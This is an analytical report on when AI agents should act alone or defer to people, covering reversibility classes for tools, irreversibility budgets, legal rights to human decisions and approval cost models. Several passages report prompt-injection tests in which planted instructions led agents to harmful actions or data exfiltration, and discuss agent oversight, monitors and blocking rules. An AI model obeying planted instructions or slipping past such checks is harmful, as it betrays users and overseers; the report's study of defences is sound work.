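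These are the lowest-cost reversals. If the item sells out before the AI can add it again, the AI may have to keep searching, so the cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking a person first whenever an action has no acceptable guaranteed limit on the cost of reversing it. But that limit depends on what counts as undoing. A customer who regrets an order usually wants a refund rather than a full cart, and getting the refund costs 1 before shipping and 10 afterwards, with no risk of endless searching.

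### Restoring and compensating

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever acts must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the payments AI overwrites a supplier's bank details with the wrong account number. If the company's database keeps old versions, the first condition holds. The second fails if only the finance director can reinstate an old version. The third fails as soon as the bank sends money to the wrong account, because correcting the record won't bring the money back. A log of every change may meet only the first condition.

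When the company cannot exactly restore the earlier state, it may still be able to *compensate*, which means taking a further action that leads to an acceptable result. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. The idea comes from database engineering. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described *sagas*, long processes whose steps have compensating steps to run if something fails later.

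Zhai and colleagues argue that once an AI has taken a compensable step that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid the need to compensate for it. This follows directly from their definitions. A better model can't unsend an email, but a company can add a cancel function to its software or schedule the irreversible steps last. They also propose that when a user changes the instructions midway, the AI should return to just before the first compensable step that conflicts with the new instructions and keep everything earlier. In tests with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting over and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

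### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes, for software that checks an AI's request to use a tool before the tool runs.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading rows from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, before any outsider sees the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
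| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Creating a database table, which the AI can delete again | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Sending a message to someone outside the company | Never act alone |

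Creating a table is R2 because deleting it can leave traces, such as an empty internal table the database made to number rows. Sending a message is R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may already have read it.

A person may still authorise an R4 action, but that doesn't make it easier to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that reversibility depends on the tool and the effort of rolling back, whoever gives permission. They separate drafts and pending records, which are easy to reverse, from final filings and payments. A company can therefore often make an AI's action reversible by having the AI prepare a pending payment for someone else to release.

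The classes also leave out how serious a mistake would be. A thank-you note to a supplier is R4, while a €200,000 order that the company can cancel for a small fee is R2. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't offer the classes as a replacement for limits based on severity.

With AI assistance, they classified 536 tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0 and 21.5% in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are R4. These are shares of tools rather than of actions, and each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect. For example, a tool that can make any change to a database is R4, even if a company uses it only to correct spelling.

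Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the original class, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The ratings mostly agreed at the extremes, matching for 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools. But of the 31 tools originally in R1, Sufi left one there and moved the other 30 to higher classes. This is worrying because R1 is the class where the suggested rule lets an AI change something before telling anyone. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count incidental effects, such as an automatic notification that an outsider might see.

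Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the 51% match as a measure of accuracy. For 139 of the 148 ratings, Sufi approved an AI's proposals in batches, and no independent reviewer took part.

### Would the classes stop an attack?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 test runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. In some runs, the model came across malicious instructions that the test's designers had planted. These attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of them Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action.

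A simple rule that requires a person's approval before any change to data would have applied to 18 of the 29 actions. The new rules would have required approval for all 29. Once the AI has read data, the new rules classify any later request that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the new rules would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule.

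All 11 extra cases came from treating fetching a web page as a possible leak, since the address an AI requests can carry data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching as ordinary reading, their rules also caught only 18. The result is therefore better evidence for tracking where data can go than for the five classes themselves. Asking a person is also an incomplete defence. The people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreach.

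### When undoing destroys later work

Restoration first requires a saved copy, but using that copy can do new damage. In eight of one set of tests, a colleague edited a file after an AI had edited it. In all eight, restoring the saved copy removed the AI's edit but also erased the colleague's work.

A more careful procedure compared the saved copy with the later versions and removed only the AI's change. This worked when the colleague had edited a different paragraph. When both had edited the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database, where deleting a table that the AI had created restored the database's original state exactly but also deleted a row that someone had since added. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect recovery.

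An action can become impossible to undo cleanly once someone else builds on its result, which may happen minutes later for a shared supplier list or years later for an archive.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the means of recovery. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in an editor with formatting. They also tested Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. The documented way of undoing a recorded change failed to restore an unfinished merge of two versions, which contradicted one of their own R1 labels.

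Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to check particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. The edits always came one at a time. The test software made the backups and merged the files, which the classifier can't do. Waghmare and Sufi also say that their evidence doesn't establish that every label is right or that the system reduces harm in real use.

### From side-effect penalties to undo checks

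Earlier researchers tried to make an AI cautious about irreversible effects through its reward. An AI that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path if nobody thought to penalise that. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for closing off possibilities. Suppose there are 100 possible situations, and the AI could still reach 90 of them after doing nothing but only 60 of those after its action. The penalty is

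(90 − 60) / 100 = 0.3,

multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more situations than breaking one, so it costs more. A simpler penalty, for making the starting situation unreachable, would be the same in both cases.

Designers need to define "doing nothing" carefully. If they compare everything with the starting situation, an AI in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because eating it can't be undone. If they compare everything with a world in which the AI never acted, an AI that has earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and count its delayed effects too. This removed both incentives in their small simulated worlds.

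A later method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises changes in the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts it to AI agents based on language models. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score each proposed action against a cautious default. The weight on the penalty rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. Controlling the long-run rate suits frequent small losses better than a single loss that would bankrupt a company.

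Because these agents act through named tools, engineers can also write down in advance how to undo each action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) did this and blocked any action without a good enough recovery path. It tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Blocking raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models improved, but Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest score without blocking, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Blocking probably hurts a capable model more by stopping correct actions than it helps by stopping mistakes. The scores don't measure how much harm blocking prevented, and the tested version refused actions outright, which may lower scores more than asking a person would.

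### How reversible actions add up

Even if each action can be undone on its own, it may not be possible to undo all of them together. The packaging company can return one unwanted order to a supplier, but if it tries to return a thousand, the supplier may have neither the cash nor the space to take them back. Small losses also add up when each reversal recovers only part of the cost.

Sahoo (2026) warns in *The Controllability Trap* that a military AI's minor steps can together become irreversible, even when people authorised each one. Sahoo proposes an *irreversibility budget*, in which each action has a score from 0 to 1 and the AI must stop for a person's authorisation when its total reaches a limit set by the commander. In an invented scenario with eight surveillance drones, each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a budget of 25, so they can't all use their full allowance. Sahoo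 doesn't test the proposal, and it depends heavily on the scores. If every returnable order scores 0, even a thousand of them add nothing to the total.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, measure each action by the loss that would remain after recovery, and keep one running total for all of a company's agents. In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepted up to $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure a day. A price alert then prompted all the agents to buy at once. With only the individual caps, the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

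The shared budget kept exposure within the limit in every run. A typical purchase was about $15,000, of which the company could recover 75% on average, leaving an expected loss of $3,750. To be cautious, the software charged 52% of the price, or $7,800, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. The budget therefore runs out after 32 such purchases, with an expected loss of

32 × $3,750 = $120,000,

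about half the limit. This caution has a price. The software let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and ordinary buying afterwards had to wait until the budget refilled.

The budget can fail when the event that triggers the purchases also makes them harder to reverse. If the recoverable share falls from 75% to 25%, the company loses $360,000 on the same 32 purchases. A shock of this size pushed the company over its limit in 59% of runs, while the running total still showed it to be safe. Agents tend to act together. In recordings from a public benchmark, a planted instruction led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action.

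### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic classed 0.8% of the actions it sampled as irreversible, or about 8,000 out of nearly a million. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions on a job would take one or two irreversible ones. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which would be R4. Anthropic also found that 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

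The true share of irreversible actions could be higher in many kinds of work. Anthropic sampled individual actions, so long programming jobs with many file edits carry extra weight. It also judged each action in isolation, so it couldn't detect reversible actions that add up to an irreversible result. Other errors may have made the estimate too high, since Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest kinds of action were tests. Anthropic didn't report how many of the irreversible actions were mistakes, which a company would need to know to calculate its expected loss.

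Studies that count more kinds of action report larger shares. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler classed 22% of tool uses in public benchmark recordings as having outside effects, but these include creating and updating records, which people can often reverse. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, estimates use from downloads of published tools. The share of tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

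Most of that growth came from general-purpose tools that let an AI operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools are particularly hard to classify in advance because the same mouse click can open a menu or send a payment.

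## Decisions reserved to people by law and company rule

Most of the reasons given so far for keeping a person in charge concern results. The AI may have different aims, know less than a person would, or do damage that nobody can undo. These reasons would all be weaker for an AI that was more accurate, shared its principal's aims, and stopped before irreversible steps. But lawmakers and AI companies also reserve some decisions to people for reasons that would still apply to such an AI.

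### Reasons that would survive a better machine

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the error until one conscientious official looked into the result.

Even if the housing office replaced that program with one that made fewer mistakes than its officials do, applicants would still have reasons to want a person involved. They may want to explain something that no database contains. They may also want to contest a refusal. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to do so, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. Somebody should have to answer for the office's mistakes, and a program can't be fired or testify in court. The office also uses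 public power, which citizens accept partly because officials answer to judges and voters.

People also value choosing for themselves. An AI might pick a better career for someone than she would, but she could still reasonably want to make the choice because it is her life.

These reasons support different arrangements. If the AI acts first and a person checks afterward, an applicant can still be heard and contest a refusal, as long as the office can reverse it before she loses her home. The head of the office could be accountable for the program as a whole without deciding each case. But someone who wants to choose her own career can accept only advice from the AI.

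*The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among supporters of the general idea that some decisions should be reserved to people. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, argues that a right to human decision would fit among existing human rights because it has similar justifications, such as due process, equality and dignity.

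### Huq's case against the right

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. People choose the data and the goals for every program, so in a loose sense every decision is already partly human. Huq argues that the right is meaningful only if a person judges the case after the program has classified the applicant.

Huq doubts that reserving decisions to people protects dignity. An official with a long queue may rank applicants in minutes, expose their failings and take a dislike to some of them, and many people might prefer an impersonal program. Courts and welfare offices also aren't always easier to understand than algorithms. The wish for human contact may be a habit that later generations won't share.

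Huq's strongest argument is that human review can add more mistakes than it removes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. Huq doubts that judges were responding to relevant facts the guidelines left out. In studies of probation officers, overriding a risk-assessment tool also made predictions less accurate.

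Suppose the housing program refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and an official reviews every refusal. She reverses 70 of the wrong refusals, but also 90 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 30 wrong refusals and creates 90 wrong approvals, so her review raises the number of errors from 100 to 120.

This count treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrong refusal does more than about 1.3 times (90/70) as much harm as a wrong approval, the review reduces the total harm, though the office must still pay for it. The official would also do better if she reviewed only the cases applicants contested, since someone like Taylor, who knows the record is wrong, has more reason to appeal than someone whose record is right. Huq's argument is therefore stronger against automatic review of every case than against a right to appeal.

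Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing European right has failed on every justification for it, but still wants people involved before, after and "above" the automated decision by designing, contesting and supervising the system.

### What the defenders say is lost

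In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi object that the case for replacing flawed human judgement leaves out the emotional and moral side of decisions about people. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka develops this into an argument that doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes. Susienka argues that when a judge imposes a life sentence or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for a human life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. Without it, the decision fails to respect the person's dignity, even if every expert would have agreed with the AI.

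In Susienka's view, handing over such decisions also harms the people who hand them over, because they lose the capacity to take responsibility for one another. The argument covers only some high-stakes decisions, especially those of people with existing duties, such as judges and doctors, and Susienka would leave the exact boundary to public debate. (Susienka names Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, although Huq's article argues against one.)

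Huq's hurried official would not satisfy Susienka either, because an official who barely looks at a case bears no moral weight. The kind of decision Susienka defends takes time and attention, so a state could provide it only for a limited number of cases. That is a good reason to reserve few decisions for people and give each one enough staff.

### When the person in charge has no control

Many laws require a person to sign off on a decision and assume that the person will exercise judgement. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people usually can't provide the oversight expected of them. This agrees with the evidence that people can sign off without exercising judgement. The policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty program by pointing to the person who supervises it.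 Green would require agencies to show in advance that a decision is suitable for an algorithm and that their form of oversight works, and then to seek public approval.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for an AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits, cutting the work on each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee either signs the draft or, if they disagree, has to revise it, after which the department investigates the discrepancy. The referee has formal authority over every ruling, but five minutes is little time to find a mistake, and disagreeing makes more work than agreeing.

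A bad ruling goes out under the referee's name. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot switched itself off. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors, though years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

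Putting someone in charge for accountability makes sense only if that person can change the outcome. To do that, a referee would need enough time to read the file, access to the evidence behind the draft, and freedom to disagree without penalty.

### What European law reserves

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based "solely on automated processing". A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

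Outside the exceptions, the AI may advise or propose, but a person must decide. In the contract and consent cases, the company may act first and have a person check on request. Article 22 applies based on how seriously a decision affects someone, regardless of whether it can be undone. A bank's refusal of a mortgage falls under the rule even if the bank could reverse it the next day.

A company can't escape the rule by adding an employee who approves everything, according to guidance from European regulators. But Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that the law doesn't explain how to judge the quality of a human review. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court in effect looked at who had real authority, and held that producing a credit score is itself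 an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission has proposed turning Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The digital rights group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text in the Council, which represents EU governments, appeared to drop this change. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council had agreed its negotiating position the day before and still had to negotiate with the Parliament. The original Article 22 was therefore still the law.

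Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output beforehand, so a system that acts first and is checked afterward can comply.

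Article 14 makes an exception for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. For other uses, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk but does not single out irreversible decisions. Being able to reverse an output does little for someone who has already suffered a permanent loss.

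None of this applied yet in late 2026. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU set these later dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly delayed the Act and left its excessive demands in place.

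### Insurance refusals and weapons

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, bars an insurer's AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

The ban covers only decisions against the patient, which leaves room for software that speeds up approvals. If the insurer wrongly approves a scan, it loses the price of the scan, but if it wrongly refuses one, the patient's disease may get worse during the appeal. Huq worries that reviewing only one kind of outcome will distribute errors unevenly, but that is an advantage here because wrongful refusals are much harder to put right.

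Military decisions can be irreversible, yet US policy doesn't require a person to approve every use of force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also limits the weapons' discretion. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

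The directive exempts some weapons from that senior review, including human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A wrong shot and a missile that gets through while an operator is deciding both cause permanent losses.

US policy requires a person to approve the use of nuclear weapons beforehand. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. An administration can replace a posture review or a Pentagon directive by itself, but it needs a new law to change the statute.

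"Informing" is the hardest part of the nuclear promise to keep. A president with minutes to respond to an attack depends on what the warning systems report. If an AI has filtered those reports, it has already influenced the decision, much as the AI that drew up the supplier shortlist did.

### What AI developers reserve

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. It also leaves more to the model's judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. For long autonomous tasks, a 2025 edition required an agreed scope that covered acceptable side effects and the points at which the model must pause for approval.

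Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

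Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives more detail about timing. Because waiting for people slows long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But it should take special care before a destructive action, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This reasoning is close to the option-value argument. The constitution also calls for extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that people could not take back.

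These documents describe what developers want their models to do. Article 22 gives people a right they can enforce, whereas a model follows its developer's rules only as well as it has been trained to. A company also needs rules about which decisions its staff may hand over to a model.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies disclose a list of the decisions they will not delegate. They focus on approvals that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong. Their examples include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and shutting agents down. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as its agents do more of the research, but it hasn't said which.

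Under the proposal, companies would also report every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision. They would also show that the people approving decisions use their own judgement, for instance by testing whether they catch planted flaws. The list of reserved decisions would be useful even without such tests, because outsiders could see when a company removed a decision from it.

Naming a person who can stop an AI also doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped quickly. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which an OpenAI monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run ended 2.5 hours after the review began. An agent can do a lot in that time, so the power to stop it is a poor substitute for prior approval when its actions can't be reversed.

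### What people want to keep

Surveys give some idea of which tasks people would rather not hand over to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life, saying how much of it an AI should do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (everything).

The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37). It was lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of the answers were "none". People were divided on personal finance, where 17% would hand over the whole task and 19% none of it. Across all areas, people chose complete delegation 15% of the time.

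People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, as one would expect if they value doing some things themselves, but the link was weak. After adjusting for other factors, people who were extremely worried wanted about 0.3 points less automation than people who weren't worried at all, while people who trusted the AI completely wanted about 1.9 points more than people who didn't trust it at all. These are correlations, and trust can include beliefs about whose interests an AI serves. Still, they suggest that many people would delegate more to an AI they considered reliable. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly predicts that the public's preference for human decisions by government may fade.

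Wheeler and colleagues conclude from written answers that people often wanted to keep some involvement, oversight or final authority. Two thirds of the 2,156 usable answers asked for help or collaboration, and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a power such as approval or the final say. One person, for example, wanted an AI to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so others may have taken their own final say for granted.

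The participants were unusually comfortable with AI: 62% viewed it positively, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. The researchers also chose the tasks to cover common activities, so the results can't show whether people are less willing to hand over the ones that are hard to undo. Nearly all the tasks were things people do for themselves, and someone who would let an AI book her flights may feel differently about one that decides whether she gets housing assistance.

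## Criteria for when an AI should advise and when it should decide

When neither the law nor the people affected require a person to make a decision, how to divide authority between the AI and a person depends mostly on how much harm mistakes would do and how much time and effort checks would take. The hardest choice is usually whether a person should approve the AI's action beforehand or correct it afterwards.

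### Overruling only when it pays

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call *contingent delegation*. The agent starts a project without asking, and the principal evaluates it later and can stop it, but only at a high cost. One of their examples is a president, who makes certain decisions freely but can lose that authority through impeachment.

In the model, the principal sometimes gains a little and sometimes a lot by replacing the agent's project with her own favourite, and the reversal cost, *c*, lies between the two gains. She knows in both cases that her favourite would be better for her than the agent's choice, but she overrules the agent only when the stakes are high and lets the choice stand when they are low.

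Suppose the packaging company's AI picks the wrong courier, and cancelling the contract costs €900. The company should keep the courier if the mistake will cost €300 over the life of the contract, but cancel if it will cost €3,000. So a mistake that the company notices in time never has to cost more than *c*, the cost of reversing the decision.

Letting an AI decide saves the company from having to approve each decision in advance, but the company has to weigh this benefit against the mistakes it notices too late.

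### Approval first or act then check

The following comparison combines the parts discussed so far and is not an established result. It adds up the average loss from one action under each arrangement.

With approval first, every proposal costs *r* for the reviewer's time and *w* for the delay. The reviewer also refuses some good proposals, at an average cost of *k* per proposal. She stops a share *h* of the wrong proposals, and each one she misses causes the standing loss, *L*. With an error rate of *q*, the total is

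*r* + *w* + *k* + (1 − *h*)*qL*.

With act then check, every action costs *s* for the later check. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the probability that someone notices a wrong action in time to reverse it. Reversing it costs *c*, and a wrong action that nobody notices in time costs *L*. The total is

*s* + *q*[*dc* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

Approval first is therefore cheaper when

*q*[(*h* − *d*)*L* + *dc*] > *r* + *w* + *k* − *s*.

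The left side is the amount approval saves on mistakes. It grows when the reviewer catches more mistakes beforehand than the later check would, and when mistakes are expensive to reverse. The right side is the extra cost of asking first. The formula assumes *c* is no greater than *L*, since otherwise the company would leave the mistake alone.

In each of these cases, the AI is wrong 2% of the time, an uncorrected mistake costs €1,000, and asking first costs €5 more than checking later.

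| Action | *c* | *d* | *h* | Approval saves | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | €20 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −€5.6 | Act then check |
| Payment | €900 | 0.3 | 0.6 | €11.4 | Approval first |
| Payment, overloaded reviewer | €900 | 0.3 | 0.1 | €1.4 | Set a discretion limit or withhold the power |

People who use the file notice 90% of the bad edits, which is more than the reviewer would have stopped, and each one costs little to fix. Requiring approval for these edits would lose money even if approval were free. For the payment, the later check catches few mistakes and recovers little, so approval is worth more than the €5.

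When the reviewer is overloaded, approval saves only €1.40, so it isn't worth the €5 it costs. But letting the AI pay without approval would be a poor solution, because mistakes would then cost €19.40 per payment on average, compared with €8 with an attentive reviewer.

A discretion limit can make the reviewer attentive again. Suppose that of 1,000 payments a day, 800 are for €250 and 200 are for €4,000, so the average is still €1,000. The AI makes the small payments without review. The clerk reviews the large ones and, with more time to read them, catches 60% of their mistakes. If reversing a payment still costs 90% of its value, the daily costs, excluding *s*, are as follows.

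| Arrangement | Losses from mistakes | Extra cost of approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves everything, overloaded | €18,000 | €5,000 | €23,000 |
| AI pays everything, clerk checks later | €19,400 | none | €19,400 |
| Clerk approves only the large payments | €10,280 | €1,000 | €11,280 |

If no limit separates the dangerous payments from the rest, the company can keep the AI out of the bank account altogether. Suppose a clerk who decides alone spends €10 worth of time on each payment and makes mistakes that cost an average of €5 per payment. The total of €15 is less than the €19.40 that the AI's mistakes cost. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks dangerous actions outright, then allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person.

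### How much to check

A reviewer can also check part of a proposal. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a Claude model that reviewed AI drafts of figures from companies' financial statements. Each lookup took three minutes, and each missed error added ten hours. The reviewer caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Those rates give the following average total time per draft, in minutes.

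| Lookups | Faulty drafts caught | Cost if 2% are faulty | Cost if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 11.2 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 48% | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| 9 | 100% | 27.0 | 27.0 |

A single lookup is better than either nine or none at both error rates in the table. If the only options were nine or none, nine would be better if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. The catch rates come from only 25 faulty drafts at each level of effort, so the best number of lookups is uncertain.

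Another option is to review only some actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose mistakes spread because later actions build on earlier ones. In its example, a review costs three times the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The exact share hardly matters, though. If the harm is €1 and a review costs €3, the model's formula implies an average cost of about €2.22 per action at the best share and €2.28 with no review.

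### When advice alone is right

Under advice, a person has to spend time on the whole decision, so she should bring something to it that the AI lacks. Aghion and Tirole's model shows when keeping the decision is worth most to her. Authority changes the choice only when she and the AI both know the facts, so keeping it is worth

*eE*(1 − α)B,

where, as before, *e* and *E* are the probabilities that the person and the AI know the facts, B is the value of her best option, and α is the share of B that she gets from the AI's favourite.

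The clerk with 1,000 payments a day had an *e* of 0.048. With *E* = 0.95, α = 0.9 and B = €20, her authority is worth about nine cents per payment. With the same values, the authority of a buyer who already knows the best supplier 90% of the time is worth €1.71 per decision. This supports leaving a decision with someone who knows the subject from experience and doesn't need to research each case. Aghion and Tirole similarly expect companies to keep control of the activities they know best.

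An AI should also advise when the right choice depends on the person's own preferences, as in choosing a logo or a career, because they may want something the AI never proposed.

When a right answer exists and the AI is the better judge, some of its accuracy is often lost if it only advises a person who then decides. Dividing the task between them may lose less. In the October 2026 update of their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better, relative to the better of the person and the AI alone, when the two handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). This comparison was exploratory and made between experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

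How a company presents an AI's advice affects whether the person receiving it adds anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends that people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) also recommends letting them request more checks before they approve anything, and notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved joint performance. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained itself, but a person helped by an explanation can still do worse than the AI alone.

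### Widening authority in stages

A company that doesn't yet know *q*, *h*, *d* or *c* can measure them as it gives the AI more authority. While the AI only advises, the company can measure *q* by comparing the AI's recommendations with what later proved right. Once the AI proposes payments for approval, the company can plant mistakes and count how many the clerk stops. Before the AI pays anyone directly, the company can send a few payments to a second account of its own and try to recall them, to learn how long a recall takes and what it costs.

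Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), recommends increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. Tomašev and colleagues propose value caps and mandatory oversight for agents that have not earned trust, and fewer restrictions for those with a good record.

The approval stage can make an AI's record look too good. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and an overloaded clerk catches only a tenth of its mistakes, the recorded error rate is 0.2%. Before raising the limit, the company needs somebody to thoroughly check a random sample of the AI's proposals.

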